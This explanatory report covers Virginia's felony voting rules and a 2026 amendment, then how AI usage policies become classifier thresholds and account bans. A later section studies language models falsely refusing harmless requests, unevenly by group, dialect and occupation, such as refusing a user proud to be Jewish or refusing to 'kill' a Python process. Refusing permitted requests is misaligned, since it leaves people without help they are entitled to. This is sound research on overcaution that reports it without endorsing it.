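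The tear gas and gang examples are easier to accept than the example of the pregnant victim. Someone can injure a person with tear gas without maiming them, and a gang can commit many violent crimes that were not common-law felonies. But anyone who commits the premeditated killing of a pregnant woman also commits common-law murder. Under Gibney's test, a statute with even one extra element does not match the old felony. A looser test would count any statute whose elements include all those of an old felony.

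The table shows how five convictions come out under each way of reading the January order, for someone who has left prison.

| Conviction | Judging by the facts | Elements include those of an old felony | Elements match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, under the ordinary statute | Loses the vote | Loses the vote | Loses the vote |
| Premeditated killing of a pregnant woman | Loses the vote | Loses the vote | Can vote |
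| Injuring someone with tear gas | Depends on the injury | Can vote | Can vote |
| Taking part in a gang's violent crime | Depends on the crime | Can vote | Can vote |
| Dealing drugs | Can vote | Can vote | Can vote |

Judging by the facts produces the most sensible results for individuals, but someone has to reconstruct what happened, perhaps decades later and from poor records. Virginia's form asking for details of a conviction suggests that officials were doing something like this with the 103 uncertain statutes. Comparing elements requires only the text of the statute, so a lawyer can do it once for each statute and the answer applies to everyone convicted under it.

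Gibney justified the strict version by citing the wording of the 1870 act and Congress's wish to stop Virginia from creating new felonies to disenfranchise Black citizens. The wording gives him reasonable support, but the purpose gives him less, at least for the killing of a pregnant woman. A statute that adds an element to an old felony applies only to people who were already guilty of the old felony, so a legislature could not use it to disenfranchise more people.

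Virginia applied the strict test to its whole criminal code. Officials cut the 284 statutes to three, which cover murder, voluntary manslaughter and involuntary manslaughter (Mirshahi, *Virginia shrinks list of disenfranchising crimes, complying with federal ruling*, 15 September 2026). According to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Felony Convictions and Voter Eligibility*, these three "exactly match the elements" of a common-law felony.

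By implication, none of Virginia's modern statutes on rape, robbery, burglary, arson or larceny matches exactly. The state could still lawfully disqualify people for any of the eleven felonies, but over 150 years its legislature had redefined most of them for reasons unrelated to voting. As a result, a person who killed someone unintentionally loses the vote for life unless the governor restores it, while a person who planned the killing of a pregnant woman could vote on release. Few people convicted of that crime are likely to leave prison, so this is more a criticism of the test than a practical problem.

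The test excluded far fewer people than the one officials had devised. King and Johnson's lawyers estimated that only about 10% of the quarter of a million people excluded in 2024 would still be barred from voting. *Nearly 235K Virginians should never have been disenfranchised, state says* (Mirshahi and Khalil, 2026) reports a state figure that implies a change of about the same size.

### Telling people that the rule had changed

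The final list appeared on the state's website three days before early voting began and less than six weeks before the 23 October registration deadline, although Virginia also allows people to register on the day they vote. The day before the deadline, Webber (2026) warned in *Thousands of Virginians with past felony convictions are now eligible to vote* that many of the more than 200,000 people affected might not realise they were eligible.

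The registration form still required applicants to say whether they had ever had a felony conviction and, if so, whether their right to vote had been restored. In *Know Your Rights* (2026), the ACLU of Virginia, whose lawyers helped bring the case, told newly eligible people to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Under the old rule, those answers described someone who could not vote. Gibney had acknowledged in August that the form discouraged people with felony convictions from registering, but he left the wording to the state for the time being, out of respect for its control of its own elections.

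The guide also suggests that the three statutes removed the problem of convictions from other jurisdictions, since it describes the bar as applying to people convicted in a Virginia state court under one of those sections. On that reading, someone convicted of murder in Maryland could vote in Virginia, while someone convicted of the same crime in Virginia could not. Alabama's final entry avoids that inequality, but registrars have to compare the laws of different states to apply it.

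### Dropping the offence category

Under a constitutional amendment that Virginia's voters approved on 3 November 2026, losing the vote no longer depends on the type of felony. According to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 3*, a person convicted of a felony cannot vote "during any period of incarceration" for it. On release, the person regains the vote "without further action required of him". This includes people convicted of murder or manslaughter, and people still on probation or parole.

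Burness reported that the amendment led 55% to 45% on election night, with most votes counted. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WHRO's *Virginia voters could OK an easier path back to the ballot* (2026). Until then, the three statutes decide who can vote after release.

A registrar applying the new rule needs to know whether the person is in prison today, not what elements a crime had in 1870 or what someone did with a canister of tear gas. That is much easier to determine, but unlike a conviction, it changes over time, so officials will need current prison records. There may also be a few marginal cases, such as someone serving part of a felony sentence at home under electronic monitoring, because the amendment does not define incarceration.

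The 1870 act could still bring the old categories back. Virginia argued that the amendment would make Gibney's order moot, but he replied in a footnote that the act would bind the state until Congress amended or repealed it. This hardly matters for people who have left prison, because the amendment lets all of them vote. But the amendment also bars people in prison for drug dealing from voting, and drug dealing was not a common-law felony. Two voting rights groups asked Gibney to let people vote from prison, but he declined to decide the question because nobody had argued it properly earlier in the case. If a court later held that the act protects prisoners, officials would again have to match each prisoner's conviction against the eleven felonies.

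### Who decides instead

After these repairs, someone still had to judge who should lose the vote. Alabama moved most of that judgement from registrars to the legislature, which can add felonies by ordinary statute but must do so in public. Registrars still decided which crimes from other jurisdictions counted. In Mississippi, the attorney general gained much of the power to decide which crimes the constitutional list covers.

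In Virginia, matching statutes gave prosecutors more influence, which they probably did not want. Suppose that two drivers each kill a pedestrian. One pleads guilty to involuntary manslaughter, and the other makes a deal to plead guilty to leaving the scene of a fatal crash, which is also a felony. Under the September list, only the first driver would lose the vote after prison, because of a bargain that was probably about the length of the sentence. Any state's list of felonies has this effect when the same conduct can lead to either a listed or an unlisted charge.

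From January 2027, the sentencing judge's decision will have more effect on who can vote. If both drivers plead guilty to the same felony, and one goes to prison for two years while the other gets probation, only the one in prison will be unable to vote, and only for those two years. Any racial disparity in who goes to prison will carry over to who can vote.

Judges and prosecutors are better placed than a county clerk to make decisions with such consequences. They work from a court record, and the defendant has a right to a lawyer and can usually appeal a sentence. But they are deciding how to punish a crime, and may never consider the effect on the defendant's right to vote. The amendment limits the harm of a bad decision mainly by making the loss temporary and restoring the vote without an application.

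## How a written AI usage ban becomes a refusal or a closed account

Virginia's lawyers could match more than a thousand modern felonies to eleven old ones by reading statutes, but an AI company has to match millions of messages a day to a few pages of prohibited uses. Staff first turn the published policy into internal guidance, which people use to label examples. Engineers then train software on the labels and set the threshold at which it flags a message.

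### What four companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) for its Claude models took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) for ChatGPT took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers its Gemini models, dates from 17 December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to models that Meta released in April 2025 for anyone to download. Meta offers newer models through an online service with separate terms, which it updated on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

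| Company | Hateful content | Sexual content | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promoting "hateful behavior" (undefined); discrimination on listed grounds such as race and religion | Depicting sex acts; content about fetishes or fantasies; erotic chats (no exceptions) | Deception, impersonation and voter suppression, with examples |
| OpenAI | "Hate-based violence" (undefined); threats and harassment | Sexual violence; intimate content without consent; sexualising minors or showing them sexual content | Campaigning (defined on a help page), lobbying and election interference |
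| Google | "Hatred or hate speech" (undefined; general exceptions possible) | "Sexually explicit content", with an example (general exceptions possible) | Misleading claims about democratic processes, made "in order to deceive" |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Harassing or bullying individuals or groups; unlawful discrimination | Sexual solicitation and violence; illegally giving minors obscene material | Disinformation; fake online engagement |

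None of the four policies defines hate. Google's is the broadest because it also forbids "the insulting of others", which, read literally, would cover a rude restaurant review. OpenAI's is narrower because it covers violence and harassment but has no separate ban on hate speech.

Anthropic's ban on sexual content has become clearer but broader. An earlier policy banned pornography and "content meant for sexual gratification", so a novelist had to guess how the company would judge the purpose of a love scene. The current policy bans depicting sex acts for any purpose, and its section on sexual content makes no exception for art, education or medicine. The novelist no longer has to guess, but the ban now covers her scene. Google still uses sexual gratification as its example and may make exceptions for artistic, scientific and similar reasons. This gives the novelist more room, but she cannot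 know in advance whether she will get an exception.

The political rules differ most. Suppose a campaign worker wants three versions of an honest fundraising email, for students, parents and pensioners, to send to 50,000 supporters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the help page that defines political campaigning, forbids segmented messages like these "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI would help write a speech making the same appeal, because a person would deliver it. Anthropic's and Google's policies mainly forbid deception, so neither rules out the emails.

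"Political campaigning" is the most carefully defined term in the comparison. OpenAI describes it as "scaled" messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and gives examples of permitted and forbidden uses. But OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", so a volunteer writing to forty neighbours can't be sure whether the ban applies.

Words such as "harmful" and "inappropriate" appear in several of the bans, usually with examples. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content" and gives graphic sexual and violent material as examples. Anthropic bans promoting the "harmful idealization" of body weight or shape, and mentions ranking people's bodies. The examples settle the obvious cases, but a school nurse writing a leaflet about healthy weight would still have to decide what "harmful" means.

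Earlier surveys had found similar problems. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), by the Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman, catalogued 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. It found that the restrictions varied widely between companies and that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that promotes free expression, examined the wording of six chatbots' rules on hate speech and misinformation in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). It judged the rules too vague and too broad by international human rights standards, which require limits on speech to be clear and narrow. It also tried 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused about 40%. Its 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, covered eight models and again criticised vague speech rules.

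Vague wording may not have caused the refusals, since a company can train a model to be cautious without changing its policy. Some of the criticism of the wording no longer applies to OpenAI's policy, but it still applies to Google's ban on "hatred or hate speech".

### Why the wording is broad, and how it changed

Companies mostly justify broad bans by pointing to risks they do not yet understand. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had banned all lobbying and campaign content because nobody knew how AI-generated material might influence democratic processes. OpenAI keeps its campaign limits to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Broad wording also lets a company act against misuse its staff did not foresee.

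OpenAI once relied more on specific rules. According to its changelog, it clarified in early 2021 that developers could not build tweet generators, and then published detailed requirements for individual kinds of use. In October 2022 it moved to an "outcomes-based approach". The next month it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began monitoring them with a mix of automated and manual methods. OpenAI therefore did more of its judging after a product was in use, and automated part of it.

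Anthropic announced its rewrite in August 2025, and it took effect that September. Users had complained that the blanket political ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with bans on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters. It also reworded its section on law enforcement, where exceptions for back-office tools had added detail but, by the company's own account, "occasionally made it difficult to understand" what the section permitted.

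Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of the company's next changes as clarifications. State media outlets and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The old policy already forbade this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic gathered them into one section. Some changes went further than clarification. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two texts and finds that the new one drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". Over two revisions, Anthropic went from forbidding a subject to forbidding dishonest ways of dealing with it.

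A policy update that only clarifies existing rules still has consequences. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) warns German product teams that their customers or legal departments can now hold them to what the text expressly says.

A company's enforcement can differ from its written policy. Google wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its latest revision "does not introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". It also said it had added language allowing exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. If both statements are right, Google was already making exceptions that its published rules did not mention.

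### From the text to a score

The table sets out a typical path from the policy to a decision. Companies combine some steps and repeat others.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who judges | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Laws, past misuse, complaints | A list of banned uses | Policy and legal staff | The full text |
| Internal guidance | The policy and hard cases | Detailed instructions | Policy staff | Usually nothing |
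| Labelling | Sample requests and the guidance | Requests marked "allowed" or "violation" | Staff, contractors or another model | Nothing |
| Training | Labelled examples | A model that declines some requests; a classifier that scores them | Engineers | Nothing |
| Threshold | The classifier's scores | A decision to pass, block or review | Engineers and managers | An answer or a block |
| Human review | Flagged exchanges | Flags upheld or dismissed | Reviewers | Usually nothing |
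| Account action | Upheld flags and the account's history | A warning, limit or closure | Enforcement staff or software | A notice or lost access |

Internal guidance can contradict the policy it is meant to explain. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's standards for its own chatbots, and Dawn published the report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people because of protected characteristics such as race. They also permitted sensual conversations with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples concerning children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and the company had removed them. Until then, anyone who judged a chatbot's answers by the guidance would have approved conversations that Meta's policies prohibited.

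Labelling turns uncertain wording into definite answers. Suppose ten people label a request for a comic speech in which a real senator promises to abolish Mondays. Anthropic forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real official, but another part of its policy allows clearly disclosed parody. Six labellers mark a violation because the request doesn't mention a disclaimer, and four see an obvious joke. If the company records only the majority view, the request enters the training data as a violation, and engineers using the data can't see the disagreement. If the company records the split, the classifier may learn to score such requests at about 0.6. The engineer who sets the threshold then decides whether they count as violations, perhaps without ever seeing the request.

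Some systems skip part of this work by giving a model the written rules with each request and asking whether the request breaks them. OpenAI released such rules in March 2026 for developers whose products teenagers use, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), but they did not include all of its internal policies. With this method, the rules can be reworded without retraining the model, but the model still has to interpret words like "graphic".

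Developers also train the main model to tell similar requests apart. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people mention violence when they discuss the news, write fiction or express fear. The company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these uses from conversations that move towards threats or real planning. The model usually writes a refusal as it would any other reply, without producing a separate score, so engineers have no threshold to adjust. They can make it refuse less often only by changing its training or standing instructions.

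Many bans depend on facts that are not in the message. Google's rule on political claims requires an intention to deceive, and OpenAI's campaigning rule depends on how many people will receive a text. But the message may contain only a request for "a short email asking people to vote for Garcia on Tuesday". The sender could be writing to a cousin or to an entire city. A classifier has to estimate the audience from clues such as the request's tone or a mention of a mailing list. Judge Gibney avoided a similar problem in Virginia by comparing the elements of crimes instead of reconstructing what each person had done. A classifier has no court record to compare with the rule, so it relies on the wording of the request and the rest of the conversation.

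Meta is even less able to enforce its policy for Llama 4, because people can run the downloaded model on their own computers, where Meta cannot see the requests. It can train the model to refuse before releasing it, but afterwards it largely depends on others to report violations through the email address and web links in the policy.

### Moving the threshold

Forbidden requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is forbidden, and a classifier catches 99% of the forbidden requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, 100 are forbidden, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags, about 1 in 100, are correct.

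If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. When harmful requests are rare and the classifier catches nearly all of them, *f* must be about as small as *p*. In the example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 10,000, not 1 in 100.

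Engineers can reduce *f* by raising the threshold. The second row of this table is the example above, and the other rows show how many harmful requests the system might miss at other settings.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 0 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
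| High | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Very high | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

Moving from the low to the very high threshold spares about 9,900 harmless requests and misses 19 more harmful ones. That may be a good trade if the 19 involve crude insults, but a terrible one if they involve instructions for making a nerve agent. A company therefore has good reason to set a different threshold for each category, so it may enforce one ban much more strictly than another that looks equally firm in the policy.

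A provider can also vary its safeguards by user. Anthropic lets people apply for "adjusted safeguards" in some fields where the same knowledge can help or harm, and names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. An approved researcher can then get answers that the system would withhold from others who asked the same question.

Violations can be rarer in practice than in the example. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, about 1 in 500 of the example classifier's flags would be correct. The 0.002% figure is rough because it represents only about five conversations, and it depends on how Anthropic's own analysis tool applied the rules.

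Human review removes many of the mistakes but takes time. Suppose reviewers check all 10,098 flags from the example, and uphold 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. They would uphold about 94 correct flags and 200 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the requests they confirmed as harmful would be harmless. At two minutes a flag, review would take about 340 hours for every million requests. A company with billions of requests would have to raise the threshold for flagging, use software for a second check or send only some flags to people.

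### From a flag to a closed account

A small error rate adds up when someone uses a system often. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a person who sends 200 harmless requests a month has an 87% chance of at least one flag. The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, so a toxicologist whose ordinary questions resemble the labelled violations could get dozens of flags while an accountant gets none. Closing accounts after a single flag would therefore lock some people out because of the work they do.

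Anthropic acknowledges that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. But it has lowered the standard for acting against an account. As Rijo notes, the company used to reserve the right to restrict or end access if it learned that someone "violated" the policy. Since November 2026 it has needed only to "suspect that you may have violated" it. The new text adds warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, so a suspicion need not lead to closure. "Suspect" also describes more accurately what a classifier's score can support. Still, the company can now follow its own policy and close the account of a user who has broken no rule.

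Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a more gradual process. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, and notifies users when it confirms a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account. Restricting the whole account could be much more serious than cutting off a chatbot, since many people keep their email and documents there. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it does not have to confirm a breach of any listed rule first.

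Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or roughly 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). At that rate, a person is unlikely to have considered each case at length. It also acts against accounts that breach its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so the total is a poor guide to how many people lost access because of what they asked Claude to write.

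## Who is refused: words, dialects and identities as proxies for harm

A toxicologist can be wrongly flagged because her questions resemble the misuse a classifier was trained to detect. People can also be wrongly flagged because of the dialect they write in, the group they belong to or the group they ask about. John Fielding Burns knew whom his list of crimes would exclude from voting when he drafted it for Alabama, but a classifier can end up using a proxy for a group even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

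### How a classifier picks up a proxy

Engineers usually train a classifier on examples labelled as allowed or forbidden, rather than giving it a list of words to look for. Training adjusts the classifier's scores to fit those labels, so anything more common in the forbidden examples tends to raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

Suppose a company has 100,000 comments, and labellers have marked 10,000 of them as abusive. Bullies often use "gay" as an insult, so the word appears in 300 of the abusive comments (3%) and 450 of the other 90,000 (0.5%). That makes it six times as common in abusive comments, so a simple classifier that counts each word as separate evidence will multiply the odds of abuse by six whenever "gay" appears.

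Someone then writes "my gay brother is getting married". The other words give the comment a score of 0.2, or odds of one to four. The word "gay" raises the odds to six to four and the score to 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the system blocks the comment. Every label in the training data was correct, and most of the comments containing the word were harmless, but the classifier still learned to raise a comment's score when the word appears.

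According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which summarises the early research, Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that words for groups could become false signs of abuse if abusive training examples contained them too often. They proposed testing for this with artificial sentences. For instance, an engineer could compare the scores for "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man", and any difference would have to come from the one word that changed.

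Wrong labels can also create a proxy. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used collections of labelled tweets more often labelled a tweet offensive if it had features of African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Models trained on those collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. That year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found a bias against African American English in all five.

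The choice of labellers also affects what a classifier blocks. Sap's group reported in 2022 that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore block harmless African American English and let racist abuse through.

Word blocklists are cruder, because they remove any text that contains a listed word. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a huge collection of web pages filtered with a blocklist and found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. According to later work cited by Haq and Saldías (2026) in *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automated filters remove so much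 of it. The remaining text contains few harmless examples of the dialect, so training a model on it is less likely to correct a bad association.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that filters still had this problem. It tested the safety filters of image generators using five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, intervened on 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than for Standard American English. Another had a gap of 28.3 points for Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. To check whether unfamiliar spelling caused these gaps, the study also tested standard prompts with a similar amount of mistyping, and concluded that the dialects themselves were responsible. But the gap was close to zero for Indian English.

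### Measuring false refusals by group

The false refusal rate for a group is the share of its harmless requests that a model refuses:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests.

If a group's members send 1,000 harmless requests and the model refuses 30, the group's false refusal rate is 3%. The rate excludes requests that the policy prohibits, because otherwise a group that sent more of them would seem to be treated worse even if the model classified every request correctly.

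A "group" here can be the people who ask or the people they ask about. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help a student with an essay on volcanoes because the student is Muslim. If it instead refuses to explain Ramadan, it withholds the explanation from everyone who asks, Muslim or not.

Whether the request is harmless matters just as much. A model that refuses to write insults about Muslims more often than insults about Christians gives Muslims more protection. A high refusal rate for prompts about a group therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model is shielding the group or making it hard to discuss.

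### Refusing to insult some groups more than others

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied only harmful requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that members of some group do not deserve good schooling or healthcare. They filled each template with each of 41 groups and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

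The models refused the same request more often for some groups than for others. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. Among religions, the models most often refused to attack Jews and Muslims and least often refused to attack Taoists. Two of the three models refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

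Khorramrouz and Levy interpret this as stronger protection for marginalised groups than for dominant ones. Taoists do not fit that account, since they are a small minority in most countries. The pattern may depend more on how often safety training text includes attacks on a group. English-language abuse targets Jews and Muslims much more often than Taoists.

Every prompt in this study asked for something harmful, so no refusal was a false refusal, and the errors were the cases where a model complied. A model that writes degrading posts about Canadians but not about Mexicans has failed to apply a ban on hateful content to Canadians. All three models date from 2024 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rankings may no longer hold.

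### Harmless remarks about a group

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested both harmless and harmful prompts on 21 models that anyone can download. One test set was ToxiGen, which contains about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, roughly half of them hateful and half harmless.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Caution about discrimination is presumably meant to protect groups such as Jewish people, but a slightly older model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. Its stated reason was that its reply might seem discriminatory.

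These rates depend on whether ToxiGen's "harmless" labels are right, and some of the machine-written statements are probably borderline. The count of refusals is reliable, since two judge models from different companies sorted the answers and agreed closely, putting Llama-3.1-8B's overall refusal rate at 8.6% and 8.7%.

Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different races, genders, professions and beliefs, so mentioning a group is not always enough to cause a refusal. ToxiGen consists of bare statements of opinion, which may look more like the start of an argument. The model seems to have reacted to a group's name combined with that kind of statement.

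Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but most of their figures don't support this. The claim rests mainly on Airavata, a model built for India, which produced harmful answers to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. DeepSeek-R1-7B did so for 0.05% of them, its best result, compared with 0.59% for hateful prompts about Jewish people.

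Pictures can trigger unequal refusals too. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked questions such as "Describe this person." They used ten images and ten questions for each group and asked every question ten times. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, but two refused often:

| Group pictured | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
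|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Both models refused most often for pictures of Asian people, and more often for white people than for Black people. These refusals did not follow the usual order of disadvantage.

Each group's refusal rate comes from a thousand answers about only ten pictures, so refusing every question about one unusual picture could raise the rate by up to ten points. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps persisted in a repeat test with ten real photographs per group, which makes a fluke less likely. Some of the refusals were also reasonable. Four of the ten questions invited the model to guess at things like personality, and declining to judge a stranger's character from a face is arguably the right answer. The gaps remained on the questions about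 visible things. However, both models are from 2024, and the four models that almost never refused show that the problem was avoidable.

### What users reveal about themselves

The pictures and statements above vary the people a request is about. To learn how models treat the person asking, researchers usually add a short biography to the prompt. Haq and Saldías built on an experiment by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who attached biographies to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with poor English, someone with little education or someone from outside the United States.

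Haq and Saldías tested whether a model reacts to an identity the user states or to one it could infer from the user's dialect. They took 2,219 sentence openings on race, gender, religion and politics from BOLD, and asked two models to respond to each in one sentence. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The sentence openings stayed in standard English.

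One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Google's Gemma-3-12B, gave these results for the 2,201 openings counted in each version:

| How the user came across | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| African American English, no biography | 119 | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% |
| Said he was Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| Said he was white | 455 | 20.7% |
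| Said he was Black | 637 | 28.9% |

Adding a biography had a larger effect than changing the race in it. The rate rose by about 16 points when the user said he was white, and by a further 8 points when he said he was Black instead. The user's job may have contributed to the first rise. It plainly affected one answer to the Black user, which ended by wishing him luck with his sales work.

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that prompts in dialect get past the model's safeguards, but most of these rates are low only in comparison with those for users who stated an identity. Compared with standard English and no biography, only Singlish produced far fewer refusals. African American English produced 19 more in 2,201, a difference small enough to be chance.

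Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright, and users who said they were white got the most of those, 15. The other 97.8% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Many of the openings stop mid-sentence, as in "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", so asking for the rest is a natural response, even if it isn't a helpful one. Haq and Saldías argue that both kinds of refusal leave users without an answer. They also point out that the openings were identical in every version, so the missing words cannot explain why the Black user met more evasions than the white one. Both points are fair, but the experiment is better evidence of unequal helpfulness than of an overcautious safety rule.

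Haq and Saldías's result also doesn't contradict the finding that image filters penalise dialect. *Not Safe for All* tested filters on prompts in dialect, whereas Haq and Saldías changed only a one-line instruction to a chatbot, using wording they had drafted with an AI's help. Neither experiment used conversations by native speakers.

In *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), personal details affected refusals on a medical subject. The researchers invented 627 women who had had abortions, matched in age, race, education and religion to the patients in an older survey about stigma. Six models each filled in the survey three times as each woman. Only Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly refused. It refused at least once for 107 of the women, and all three times for 17.

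Refusals were more common for women aged 15 to 18, women who had not finished high school, very religious women and women in the "Other" racial category. These groups are small, with about 35 women in the youngest, and some overlap, since many 16-year-olds have not finished high school. The models were also playing the women rather than answering them, so someone who asks for support after an abortion might get a different response. Still, refusals in such a survey would leave a researcher with less information about the youngest women, whose experience may be the hardest to learn about in other ways.

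### Lawful work that resembles misuse

Some people ask alarming questions because of their jobs. A security researcher asks how malware spreads, a biologist asks what makes a virus more contagious, and a sexual-health educator asks for a frank explanation of a sex act. An AI model can refuse any of them because of the subject alone, even if they don't mention their identity or write in dialect.

Language models sometimes refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas used XSTest, which includes questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a program. Llama-2, an old Meta model, refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Al Hasan and Biswas also used OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless prompts that superficially resemble requests for illegal, sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited content. Llama-3-8B refused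 11.1% of these and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8%.

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless OR-Bench prompts had almost no relation to how often it answered harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of the harmful prompts. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

For a given set of model scores, moving the refusal threshold trades missed misuse against false alarms. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A company therefore can't assume that safety requires its false refusals of biologists or programmers.

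These tests do not record anyone's occupation, so they cannot show how much more often virologists are refused than accountants. To find out, a company could collect ordinary questions from people in both jobs and ask reviewers who know each field which ones its policy allows. The virologists' questions would be harder to judge, because a detailed question about making a virus more contagious may be prohibited for anyone without special approval. Refusing it would then be correct under the policy, even if the virologist had a good reason to ask.

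### Vague wording or training data

None of these experiments changed the wording of a usage policy and then trained a new model to test the effect. They can show that a gap exists, but readers have to infer its cause from the kind of request involved.

Vague wording is a poor explanation for why models refuse insults about some groups more often than others. However a company defines hateful content, a post saying that Canadians do not deserve schooling is as hateful as one saying the same about Mexicans. Uneven training examples could easily produce the difference. Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate causes, but they found that changing Gemini's adjustable safety filters from off to their least strict setting made little difference to its answers. This suggests that most of the refusals came from the model's training rather than the filters.

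The same reasoning applies to the remark about being proud to be Jewish, which no sensible reading of a ban on hate would cover. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that developers' safety examples mostly involve prominent groups, but they could not check the data.

Liao and colleagues say the content of the refusals supports a "policy-driven" explanation, because one model often gave safety disclaimers and the other openly declined. But a model can learn stock phrases from examples without following any rule about when to use them. And a real policy against judging people by appearance would apply to every face equally, so it would not explain why the models refused more often for Asian people.

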